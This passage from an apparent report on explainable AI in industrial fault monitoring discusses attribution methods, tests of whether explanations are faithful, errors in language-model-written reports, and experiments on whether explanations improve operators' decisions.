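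The researchers had data on 1,197 production batches, or about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 measurements from 200 production steps. They trained a model to predict each batch's yield and used SHAP to calculate how much each measurement contributed to each prediction. They scored each step by adding up the average size of its measurements' contributions. An implantation step, which introduces impurities into the silicon, scored highest at 4.18, followed by an etching step at 2.30. Engineers could not adjust these measurements directly, but they could choose which machine carried out each step. For both steps, the attributions linked one machine to higher predicted yield.

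To test both choices, the company divided 24 silicon wafers from a new batch into four groups of six and treated them identically apart from these two steps. To keep its real yields secret, it reported them on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Worse etching machine | Better etching machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Worse implantation machine** | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| **Better implantation machine** | 50.6 | 86.0 |

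The researchers compared some of the worst machines with the best, which exaggerates the benefit. Compared with the average past yield, which is a fairer baseline, the two changes together reduced the loss of chips by 21.7 per cent. Company experts then proposed that the worse implantation machines caused losses by shedding particles, and the worse etching machines by scratching the wafers.

The company later used the method on another product, and the loss of chips fell by 51.3 per cent. This figure compares the months before and after the changes, without a control group, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Still, the company's usual tools had not identified the two steps responsible. For the first product, a standard linear method had missed the etching step.

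The ranking would have misled a manager who could afford only one change. Implantation ranked first, but changing only the implantation machine raised the yield by 12.4 points, while changing only the etching machine raised it by 47.5. Senoner and colleagues explain that the ranking also reflects how often the company had used each poor machine. They stress that their method finds correlations, and that only an experiment can show whether a change works. The study compares methods of analysis, not managers' decisions, so it does not show that managers who see an explanation choose better.

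### Whether performance is enough

Managers don't need explanations of individual alerts when they make repeated decisions about similar machines, with plenty of recorded failures and stable conditions. In those cases, if the model's forecasts are calibrated and it has passed a fair trial, the reasons behind a forecast don't change the cost of waiting.

The objection is weaker where failures are rare or conditions have changed, because past performance then reveals less about the next forecast. If the explanation shows that a high forecast depends on a sensor someone replaced yesterday, the manager has good reason to check the sensor before spending 40,000 euros. Hitachi ABB also could not have learned from performance figures which machines to use.

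Pashami and colleagues go further and argue that the value of predictive maintenance depends much less on the accuracy of alerts than on what operators do in response. They do not measure this, but a benchmark for metal-cutting machines allows a rough estimate of how much a diagnosis would have to be worth to justify choosing a model that provides one. Dhande, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance*, assumed that a missed failure costs 25,000 dollars, a planned repair 5,000 and a false alarm 500. A random forest reduced total costs by 70.8 per cent compared with repairing machines only after they failed. A model that also names the likely type of failure reduced them by 66.4 per cent.

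The difference is 73,400 dollars over a test set with 66 failures, of which the second model caught about 59. The benchmark does not count any savings from knowing the type of failure. If that knowledge saved more than about 1,250 dollars on each planned repair, a quarter of the repair's cost, the second model would be cheaper.

It is less clear whether real diagnoses would be good enough. In one test, the model correctly classified all 62 detected failures of three kinds, but only one of three tool-wear failures. The data were synthetic, and Dhande and colleagues, who work for Causify AI, had built into the model the same physical relationships that generated those first three kinds. In a real plant, engineers would already have to know those relationships.

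## Checking that an explanation reports what the model did

An explanation can mislead by misdescribing what the model did, or by accurately describing a model that is wrong about the machine. The table shows both failures for the hypothetical pump.

| What raised the score | What the display shows | Condition of the pump | What has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | Vibration | Worn bearing | Nothing |
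| Motor current | Vibration | Worn bearing | The explanation |
| Vibration | Vibration | Sound, but the vibration sensor is loose | The model |
| Motor current | Vibration | Sound, but running at high load | Both |

A false explanation is hardest to notice when the diagnosis is right. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses a worn pump bearing from motor current, but the explanation cites a different signal. A technician who opens the pump and finds the worn bearing will conclude that the explanation was good. Nobody learns that the model relies on motor current, and it will raise false alarms the next time the factory is busy, because the motor will draw more current.

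An expert's approval is therefore weak evidence of fidelity. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility, which is how far an explanation convinces a reader, and faithfulness (or fidelity), which is how far it reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement.

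### Removing the inputs named as important

The most direct test of fidelity is to remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and run the model again. Most models need a value for every input, so testers replace those readings with normal ones. If the output hardly changes, the original readings probably had little effect on the output.

As in the Shapley example, v(S) is the average score when only the readings in S keep their values. If N is the full set of readings and K is the set named as important, the removal test measures

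$$\Delta(K)=\bigl|\,v(N)-v(N\setminus K)\,\bigr|$$

For the developers' second pump model, which scored the morning's readings at 0.70, removing one reading at a time gives:

| Reading replaced | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Bearing temperature | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Motor current | 0.70 | 0 |

A reading chosen at random would change the score by 0.27 on average. An explanation that names vibration passes because vibration changes the score by 0.50, well above that average. One that names motor current fails. The test is better for checking how the readings rank than how large their shares are. The three changes add up to 0.80, although the score rose only 0.60 above its baseline, because vibration and temperature reinforce each other in this model.

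Checking that the shares add up is a much weaker test. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) scores SHAP's fidelity by how closely the baseline plus the shares matches the model's output. Shares of 0.40, 0.20 and 0 for the pump would get a perfect score, but so would an explanation that gave the whole 0.60 to motor current.

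Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, ran the removal test on models that forecast remaining useful life. Their data came from C-MAPSS, a public NASA benchmark of simulated aircraft engines, and each forecast used 30 operating cycles of sensor readings. They compared three methods:

- Integrated Gradients adds up how strongly the forecast responds to each reading as the readings move from a baseline to their actual values.
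- Occlusion sets a small patch of readings to zero and records the change in the forecast.
- Attention weights come from inside a Transformer, a type of neural network, and determine how much each moment counts.

In a test on 40 engines, the 20 per cent of readings that the explanation ranked highest were set to zero. A second test kept only those readings and set the rest to zero, which should give a forecast close to the original if the explanation is accurate.

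| Method | Change after removal | Difference left after restoring | Agreement after slight noise | Agreement after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 35.8 cycles | 11.7 cycles | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 35.3 cycles | 10.7 cycles | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention weights | 12.6 cycles | 39.1 cycles | 0.98 | Not tested |

Attention did much worse on both removal measures, but the comparison is not quite fair. The attention weights explained a Transformer, while the other two methods explained a recurrent network. The test also favored occlusion, because both set readings to zero to measure their importance. The paper does not report the effect of removing random readings. It is still right to recommend publishing the removal results beside the heatmap and never using these attention weights to identify a sensor, because they rank only moments in time.

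### Random weights, slight noise and retraining

Some explanations look the same whatever the model has learned. For example, a method that only marked the largest peaks in a vibration signal might convince engineers, but it would mark the same peaks for a good model and a useless one.

The randomisation test checks whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. Developers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, compute the explanation again and compare it with the original. If the two are nearly the same, the explanation does not reflect what the model learned. For a model without learned weights, developers can retrain on shuffled fault labels instead. An explanation that changes may still be wrong, so the test can reject an explanation but not confirm it. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2018 warning that heatmaps can be independent of the model, but they do not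 report running this test.

A third test adds slight noise to the readings and checks whether the explanation stays the same. The agreement figures in the table are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. All three methods scored 0.98 after noise, including the attention weights, which did badly on the removal test. Stability is not evidence of fidelity, because a method that always named vibration would score 1.

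The amount of noise should match the sensor's real accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues used 5 per cent of each reading's normal spread, which they describe as a convention. Developers should also check whether the model's score moved, because if a small change in vibration crosses a sharp threshold in the model, a faithful explanation should change too.

The earlier study *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz, 2023) scored five explanation methods on several such properties, using a network that forecasts the remaining life of an aircraft engine. Besides stability, it tested whether identical records get identical explanations, which LIME can fail because it samples at random. It also tested whether different records get different explanations, which a method that always names vibration would fail. Grad-CAM, which uses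 a network's internal layers to highlight regions of the input, was the most robust overall. Highlighting whole regions may help keep its explanations stable, but it also makes it harder to tell which reading mattered.

Retraining tests whether explanations stay the same from one trained model to another. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the same recurrent network from a different random start, agreement between the explanations fell to 0.63 and 0.56. Both sets of explanations could be faithful, because the two networks may rely on different readings. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found similar disagreement across 20 datasets. Among pairs of models that gave the same prediction, 76.8 per cent differed on at least one of the three most important inputs. After retraining, the pump's display could therefore name a different reading even though nothing about the pump had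 changed.

### When explanation methods disagree

Explanation methods also disagree with each other about the same model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can have every property users might reasonably want.

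Much of the disagreement between explanation methods arises because they measure different things. SHAP compares a reading with normal operation, while LIME measures the effect of a small change in the reading, so both can be right even when they rank vibration very differently.

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, notes that the choice of baseline, meaning what the input is compared with, can strongly shape an explanation. For example, a motor current of 103 A is slightly high compared with a pump's average of 100 A, but it may be exactly normal for the pump's load at the time. A specification should therefore state which baseline the explanation uses. For an operator, the most useful baseline is usually normal running at the same load.

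When two methods give conflicting explanations, developers can check that both used the same baseline and explained the same output, then run the removal test on each. They should not average the explanations or choose the one that engineers like best. The conflict may remain even after these checks. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines three ways of scoring fidelity and shows that any two can rank explanations differently. If the conflict remains, the display should show the abnormal readings without ranking them.

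### Correlated sensors and time series

Sensors on one machine often rise and fall together, so a removal test can reject a correct explanation. Suppose the pump has two vibration sensors, A and B, on the same bearing, and the model uses whichever reading is higher. Both show 5.0 mm/s. Replacing either reading alone changes nothing, because the other is still 5.0. Vibration then appears not to matter, although it may account for the whole score. Testers can avoid this by removing related sensors together.

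Correlation also affects the Shapley value. Suppose another model uses only A, which raises the score from 0.10 to 0.70, and the two sensors always agree. There are two ways to calculate the shares:

| Treatment of a missing reading | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a normal value, whatever the other sensor shows | 0.60 | 0 |
| Infer it from the other sensor | 0.30 | 0.30 |

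Sarpong and Commey note that the two calculations agree only when the inputs are independent. Replacement correctly shows that this model ignores B, so it suits a developer checking fidelity. But it tests the model on a combination that never occurs, with A at 5.0 mm/s and B at 2.0, where the model's output may be meaningless. Inference keeps the combinations realistic but assigns importance to a sensor that the model does not use.

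In *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied wear in cutting tools and removed one input at a time. In one case, average vibration along one axis counted strongly for the diagnosis (+3.52), while average vibration along another counted strongly against it (−3.71). Such results can confuse a reader. They warn that correlated inputs can receive opposite signs without having opposite physical effects.

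In a time series, neighbouring measurements carry much the same information, so removing one has little effect. Removing a longer stretch can create a sudden jump, and a bearing model may respond to it as it would to a ball hitting a crack. The test then measures the effect of that artificial jump. Solís-Martín and colleagues replaced the removed values with zeros, ones, the average of the stretch, or one of two kinds of random noise, but none of these is guaranteed to produce a realistic signal.

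Replacing removed readings with zeros probably created unrealistic records in part of the aircraft-engine study. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their test on engines that ran under six operating conditions. They had rescaled the readings so that zero meant the average over all the training data, which may not match any of the six conditions. Removal changed the forecast by 52 to 61 cycles for occlusion and 35 to 42 cycles for Integrated Gradients, but some of that change may come from the unrealistic records.

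The result of a removal test can also depend on the diagnosis. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) tested five attribution methods on four datasets and found that the effect of removal can vary substantially between classes. In fault monitoring, replacing readings with normal ones can make a faulty record look healthy but hardly changes a healthy record. An accurate explanation of why the model raised no alarm could therefore fail the test. Developers should report results for faulty and healthy records separately and try more than one kind of replacement.

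Developers can also use a signal whose important part is known. Baer and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, generate artificial series with the informative stretch in a known place, then compare the removal test's results with that location. For the pump, developers could add impacts at 108 Hz to a healthy recording and check whether the explanation highlights them. They must first confirm that the impacts raise the score, because a faithful explanation should not highlight impacts that the model ignores.

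Checks against engineering knowledge need the same caution. When the attributions for one Siemens network fell on peaks unrelated to the bearing fault, the problem could have been in either the network or the attribution method. Decker and colleagues used four attribution methods so that their conclusions would not depend on any single method.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a diagnosis and its attributions into a paragraph that an operator can read. This adds another source of error, because the paragraph may not match the diagnosis and attributions. Even if it does, the attributions may not reflect how the fault model reached the diagnosis, or the diagnosis may be wrong.

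Chen, Li and colleagues measured how often the text departed from the record. They gave a language model 552 records of tool wear in three versions:

- With only the predicted wear state and its confidence, 349 of the reports were in a form that could be checked. Of these, 228 included claims about influential inputs or trends, although the language model had received no such information.
- With the full evidence and a one-line instruction, only 126 of the 552 reports reproduced the numbers correctly.
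- With the full evidence, detailed instructions, and the facts and recommended action fixed in advance, 550 reports were entirely faithful to the record. The other two were unreadable to the checking software.

Given the same detailed instructions, two other language models produced 543 and 551 faithful reports out of 552. A template that filled the numbers into fixed sentences was also tested, and all of its reports were faithful.

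These reports could still describe a poor fault model. Its inputs included average vibration signals, which mainly reflect sensor offset and slow drift, and these may have indicated how long the tool had been cutting. The fault model's F1 score was 98 per cent on tools included in its training data and 56 per cent on new ones. In a second dataset, another fault model diagnosed severe wear in a tool with normal wear, and all its most influential inputs supported the error. The report accurately repeated the wrong diagnosis, with a warning that confidence was low.

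Some of the same researchers tried to add a physical check. In *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a network that diagnoses a bearing fault and also predicts the frequency of the impacts the fault causes. Software compares this prediction with the frequency calculated from the bearing's dimensions and the shaft speed. The network made 18,032 fault diagnoses on the Paderborn recordings. Its error rate was 0.03 per cent when the two frequencies were within 5 Hz of each other and 15 per cent when they differed by more than 20 Hz.

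The network's ordinary confidence detected errors slightly better than the frequency check on these recordings and much better on a second dataset. The frequency check still caught some errors that the network made with high confidence. Fourteen diagnoses with more than 99 per cent confidence were wrong, and a limit of 10 Hz flagged seven of them. But the check does not cover the 182 faults that the network classified as normal. It also fails when the diagnosis and the predicted frequency are wrong in the same way.

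One report compares a predicted frequency of 74.63 Hz with a theoretical 76.32 Hz. This agreement is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than it may appear, because the same network produced both the diagnosis and the 74.63 Hz. Each recording also lasted only 16 milliseconds, barely longer than the interval between two impacts, so the network probably inferred the frequency from other features of the signal. An engineer could check the diagnosis independently by calculating the spectrum of a recording several seconds long.

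A small language model wrote reports on 200 records. When it was given detailed instructions that prohibited unsupported claims, 12 per cent of the reports still contained them, and adding an example lowered this to 10 per cent. Some reports contained an invented estimate of remaining useful life. After the model was trained further on example reports, 2 per cent of its reports contained unsupported claims and none contained invented quantities. Finding none in 200 reports is still consistent with a true rate of invented quantities of up to 1.5 per cent.

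A language model may also change the diagnosis it is supposed to explain. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven language models data from 150 simulated runs of a chemical plant, then added a specialist model's diagnosis.

| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.7% |
| Language model after seeing the specialist's diagnosis | 77.4% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
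| Perfect choice between the language model and the specialist | 92.8% |

The language models' main error was rejecting correct answers from the specialist tool. In 295 cases only the specialist was right, and the final answer was still wrong in 140 of them. In 99 cases only the language model was right, and it switched away from the correct answer in 15. Telling the models to weigh both sources did not help, and more reasoning effort did not clearly close the gap. Kim chose a specialist that made enough errors to study, so the figures may differ for other tools.

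The study scored diagnoses, not explanations, but it implies that if a plant has validated the specialist model, any written explanation must state that model's diagnosis. Software should reject text that states a different one. Otherwise the operator may read a fluent explanation of a diagnosis the validated model never made.

### Experts' ratings of a text

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can choose the right maintenance action when a monitoring rule raises an alert. It used 6,690 multiple-choice questions made from 118 expert-written rules covering 16 types of equipment. Five experts rated 27 of the explanations that one model, Mistral Large, gave for its answers. They scored technical accuracy and relevance to a technician from 0 to 10, and most ratings were favourable.

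The researchers then reversed the comparisons in the rules, so that "above 80 °F" became "below 80 °F", and added "None of the above" as an option. The rules no longer supported the original action, but Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model on the original questions, still chose it 63 per cent of the time. None of the eight models tested chose "None of the above" more than 24 per cent of the time. This suggests that the models often recognised the general form of a rule without applying its conditions.

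The reversal may overstate the problem because a faulty sensor can read too low as well as too high, so the old action may sometimes still make sense. The test shows that good explanations of ordinary cases are weak evidence that a model will notice when conditions change. It does not show that the 27 explanations were false, because it scored answers rather than explanations and Mistral Large was not among the eight models. Newer language models may do better, but a plant would have to test the one it uses.

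Experts can detect statements that make no engineering sense. In one case, a pump's pressure was far from its target while its motor drive stayed at a constant output. The explanation described the constant output as a sign of normal load and attributed the problem to the pressure sensors. An expert gave it 2 out of 10, because the drive should have been changing speed and the likely cause was a control fault or a drive left in manual mode. But pairs of experts often disagreed. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.22 to 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the researchers put this low agreement down largely to one expert.

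Ratings can also show which text people find clearer. In the tool-wear study, three engineers gave reports on 100 records scores out of 5. Overall quality averaged 4.10 for the language model, 3.06 for a basic template and 3.67 for a better template that grouped the evidence and summarised trends. Depending on the measure, the better template achieved 59 to 77 per cent of the language model's improvement over the basic one. All three versions contained the same facts, so much of the benefit came from organising them well. The engineers did not know the true state of the tool, so they could not judge whether the diagnosis was right.

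In the bearing study, three experts compared 100 pairs of reports and rated the further-trained model 4.50 out of 5 for technical accuracy, against 3.54 for the model with instructions only. These ratings mean that the reasoning seemed consistent with the evidence record and with engineering practice. The experts could not tell from the text whether the record accurately reflected what the network did. High ratings also do not show that a reader will make a better decision, which requires a separate test.

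### Minimum checks before an explanation reaches a plant

These checks are for a fault model that has already passed tests on machines not in its training data. The pass marks are examples for the pump.

| Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Remove the named readings, in groups of related sensors and with two kinds of replacement. | The score changes more than it does for random groups in 95 of 100 faulty records. Healthy records get a separate limit. |
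| Replace the model's weights with random numbers. | The explanation names the same top reading in no more than half of 100 records. |
| Add noise within each sensor's stated accuracy. | The top reading stays the same in 95 of 100 records where the score barely moves. |
| Use a second method with the same baseline. | Both name the same top reading, or the developers can explain the difference. |
| Compare every claim in 200 written explanations with the record. | There are no wrong numbers, unsupported claims or changed diagnoses. |
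| Alter 50 records, for example by making bearing temperature the top reading. | The text changes to match every time. |

The last two checks are much easier to pass with a template than with a language model. The operator's three sentences about the pump need only a few names and numbers filled in, so a template is the safer choice for the control room. A language model may be worth the extra checking for a maintenance engineer, who has time to compare its text with the record.

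Developers should repeat the checks after retraining the fault model, replacing a sensor or changing the language model. If an explanation fails a check, the display can still show the current readings beside their normal values and the trip limit. These values come from the pump's sensors and records, so they do not depend on the explanation.

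## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can pass every fidelity check without helping anyone decide. To test whether it helps, researchers have to compare the decisions of people who see the explanation with those of people who see only the model's output. Interviews cannot replace this comparison because they record what people want from an explanation rather than how they use it.

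### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a model's wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting its right ones. As rates, they are

$$O=\frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}\qquad U=\frac{\text{right outputs rejected}}{\text{all right outputs}}$$

If there are only two possible answers, such as "fault" and "no fault", anyone who rejects a wrong output gives the right answer. The share of correct decisions is then

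$$A=r\,(1-U)+(1-r)\,(1-O)$$

where r is the share of outputs that are right. Suppose operators judge 100 outputs about the invented pump, and 90 of those outputs are right:

| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 60% |
| Correct decisions | 78 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

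With the explanation, the operators make more correct decisions overall, rejecting nine fewer right outputs but accepting two more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong output does on average more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the plant is better off without the explanation.

A rise in over-reliance is harder to see in the average when the model is more accurate. If 99 per cent of outputs were right, the same rise would lower the share of correct decisions by only 0.2 percentage points. A trial should therefore report both rates, and report false alarms and missed faults separately, because their consequences differ.

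### Factory workers checking circuit boards

The best evidence from industry comes from visual inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland. Three of the five researchers had also carried out the semiconductor study at Hitachi ABB.

Each worker had 35 minutes to check photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. The workers all saw a photograph of a faultless board for comparison and the model's quality score for each board, from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas where the board differed from faultless ones. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of faultless boards that a worker approved and the share of defective boards that the worker rejected.

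| | Score only (22 workers) | Score and heatmap (26 workers) | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Under-reliance | 6.5% | 1.4% | – |
| Over-reliance | 13.6% | 3.1% | – |
| Time per board | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | – |

Both groups saw the same scores, so the comparison isolates the effect of the heatmap from that of the prediction. But a heatmap both explains the score and shows the worker where to look, and the comparison does not separate these two effects. A plain circle around the suspected defect might have helped just as much. This matters for fault monitoring because a worker can check a marked spot in seconds, whereas an operator who learns that vibration raised the score cannot look inside the bearing.

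The evidence on over-reliance is thin because the model was wrong about only five of the 200 boards. The published rates mean that workers accepted 15 of 110 wrong outputs without the heatmap and 4 of 130 with it. Everyone saw the same five errors, and other errors might have been harder to spot. Defects were also more common than in the workers' ordinary job. The researchers excluded eight workers, including six who ran out of time, five of them from the group without heatmaps. The main result holds with all 56 workers included, and the gain in balanced accuracy is then 8.1 points instead of 7.7.

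The researchers repeated the task online with 430 people who had no experience of it. Balanced accuracy averaged 72.4 per cent without the model, 81.4 per cent with the score and 87.6 per cent with both the score and the heatmap. Over-reliance fell from 34.2 to 20.9 per cent when people had the heatmap.

In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with or without a heatmap. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent and cut under-reliance from 27.6 to 17.9 per cent, but over-reliance rose from 42.3 to 49.2 per cent. This is the same pattern as in the pump example. The paper gives no significance test for the rise, and this model too made only five errors. Still, the paper's general claim that experts with explanations overruled more wrong outputs is true only of the factory experiment.

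The difference may come from how easily people could check the output. A worker can confirm that a component is missing by comparing the right spot with a faultless board, but a radiologist can remain unsure about a faint shadow on a lung however long they look at it. The experiments did not test this idea. If it is correct, an explanation of a pump alert will help most when it identifies something the recipient can verify, such as a vibration peak at 108 Hz.

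### What studies of maintenance staff measure

Studies set in maintenance have mostly asked people about their attitudes. Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of transparency and trust on intelligent system acceptance*, surveyed maintenance experts about a workplace scenario and modelled how trust, transparency and expected performance related to the experts' intention to use an intelligent system. That intention depended mainly on how well the experts expected the system to perform. Transparency affected it indirectly, through trust and expected performance.

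These results may help a plant introduce a monitor that staff are reluctant to use. They do not show whether the staff would use it well, because someone who intends to use a monitor may accept its errors.

*Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) compared how explainable people found five classes of model and several types of explanation. Perceived explainability did not fall steadily as model performance rose, although textbooks often assume it does. In a later dissertation, Herm describes three groups of models instead of a smooth scale. The type of explanation also strongly affected the ratings. A plant could use such ratings to choose which displays to test, but the display people rate highest could still lead them to the wrong decision.

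Simon, Rauffet and colleagues, in *Trust in an Autonomous Agent for Predictive Maintenance*, consider how transparency could affect whether operators comply with advice to bring maintenance forward or postpone it. Compliance is a closer measure of decisions than trust ratings are, but it is only desirable when the advice is right, so a trial has to count compliance with good and bad advice separately.

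Neither these studies nor the test of the VIPER program with nuclear maintenance staff compared technicians' diagnoses or repairs with and without an explanation. Accuracy and completion time would be better measures. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, describes both as common, alongside questionnaires.

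Recent studies still draw conclusions about trust from questionnaires alone. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), 20 people tried three explanation methods in a program for building models. Novices reported more trust than experts, and the paper concludes that explanations improved confidence. But all 20 participants saw explanations, so the study had no comparison group. It also could not show whether the novices' greater trust was justified.

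### Explanations that persuade

Explanations can raise people's average accuracy without helping them spot the model's errors. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in their experimental study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, that earlier studies had used models much more accurate than the people using them. In that situation, anything that makes people follow the model more often raises their accuracy.

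One study used cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. One group saw the model's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the model's main reasons 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the answer and confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

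Overall, explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was right. When the model was wrong, explanations lowered people's accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions but raised it on book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the model's mistakes on book reviews without help. That exception fits the idea that explanations work best where people can check the output themselves.

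The Siemens model was also more accurate than the workers who saw only its scores, so explanations could have produced much of the gain in accuracy just by persuading workers to agree with the model. Such persuasion could not have made workers accept fewer wrong outputs, so the few decisions about those five boards matter a great deal.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing reasons for both possible answers whenever the model's confidence was low. This made people less likely to follow the model's uncertain answers, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. A plant could test a similar display for scores close to the alert level, showing the readings that suggest a fault beside those that suggest there isn't one.

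Later experiments have had mixed results. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) separated errors in the model's output from errors in the explanation. In its second experiment, 30 people recruited through a university looked for broken bars in pictures of chocolate moulds, with five seconds per picture. They always saw whether the system had classified the mould as faulty, and in half the experiment a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers wrote the classifications and placed the boxes themselves, which let them control every error.

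| Case | Share of cases | Wrong decisions without box | Wrong decisions with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault found, box in the right place | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault found, box in the wrong place | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault missed, no box | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| False alarm, box on a sound bar | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| No fault, no alarm | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| **All cases** | 100% | **24.3%** | **12.5%** |

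The boxes roughly halved the overall error rate. But when a box was in the wrong place, people made almost twice as many errors, even though the system had correctly classified the mould as faulty. Many of them evidently checked the box, saw no fault there and rejected the correct classification. Eye tracking supports this reading, because people looked at the real fault in 54 per cent of these cases, compared with 75 per cent when there was no box. An explanation that misrepresents the model can therefore make people rely too little on a model that is right.

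The overall benefit also depended on the mix of cases. If all five kinds of case had been equally common, the error rate would have been 23.5 per cent without boxes and 23.2 per cent with them.

Written explanations can increase reliance on a model without improving decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed a model's predictions more often when given a neutrally worded explanation, but explanations did not significantly affect accuracy. The most persuasive wording did not increase reliance further, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing.

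The form of explanation may matter too. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a stock-trading experiment in which the model was sometimes confident but wrong. People over-relied on the model more when explanations gave similar examples than when they listed features or rules. Showing operators a similar past case could carry the same risk for the pump. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found that user studies often had inconsistent results on trust, understanding and task performance, so a plant cannot assume that a display that worked elsewhere will work for its own operators.

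### A trial a plant could run

The acceptance test for the pump's operators already compares their decisions with and without the explanation. A fuller trial would also include wrong outputs and wrong explanations, so that the plant can measure over-reliance and under-reliance.

The cleanest design randomly assigns operators to two groups and shows explanations to only one. Both groups should see the model's score, the current readings beside their normal values, and the distance to the trip limit. If only the explanation group saw the normal values, researchers could mistake the benefit of seeing those values for a benefit of the explanation. A third group without the model would show whether the model itself helps.

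Few plants have enough operators for this. Even the Siemens experiment was limited to 56 people, the whole workforce of one shift. In a smaller plant, each operator can use both displays on different but equally difficult cases, with half the operators starting on each display.

The developers should include at least three deliberate errors:

- A loose vibration sensor produces a high score on a sound pump.
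- A failing pump gets a low score. The operator has to meet this case during a routine check, because nobody can reject an alert that never appears.
- The alert is right, but the explanation names the wrong reading.

To have a good chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 20 to 10 per cent, the plant needs roughly 200 decisions about wrong model outputs with each display. If 24 operators use both displays, each operator needs to judge about eight wrong outputs per display, or more if operators differ widely. The plant should spread the errors over several sessions, or the operators will learn to distrust a model that is normally reliable. Senoner and colleagues suspect that this happened in a medical study that mixed ordinary models with deliberately biased ones, where explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 points.

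Operators also need to know how accurate the model normally is. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which one group was told the model was 96 per cent accurate and another was told 63 per cent, to study the effect of that figure. A plant should give the figure that operators will see in service.

Faults and false alarms should occur at realistic rates in at least some sessions, since people who expect a fault in every second case may search harder than they would at work. Other sessions can contain more faults, to collect enough decisions about them. The plant can then weight the results by how often each kind of case really occurs. Take the plant with 90 real alarms and 495 false ones in 50 weeks, and suppose the trial gives these results:

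| | Wrong responses without explanation | Wrong responses with explanation | Change over 50 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults | 5% | 8% | About 3 more |
| False alarms | 30% | 20% | About 50 fewer |

The explanation would be worthwhile only if a wrong response to a real fault cost less than about 18 times as much as a wrong response to a false alarm. That condition might hold for a pump with a standby, but probably not for one without.

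Operators should have the same time limit as in the control room, which is three minutes in the pump's acceptance test, and should deal with other alarms at the same time. The Siemens researchers could reasonably exclude people who ran out of time, but in this trial a late decision should count as wrong, because in a plant the cooling could fail before the operator responds. Maintenance engineers have longer, so their trial should measure whether the first inspection finds the fault and how many healthy parts they replace.

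The main results are whether operators took the right action in time and the two reliance rates. Operators' stated trust is also worth recording for each case, if the plant compares their trust in right outputs with their trust in wrong ones. If an explanation raises both equally, it has made operators more confident in the model without making them better at judging it.

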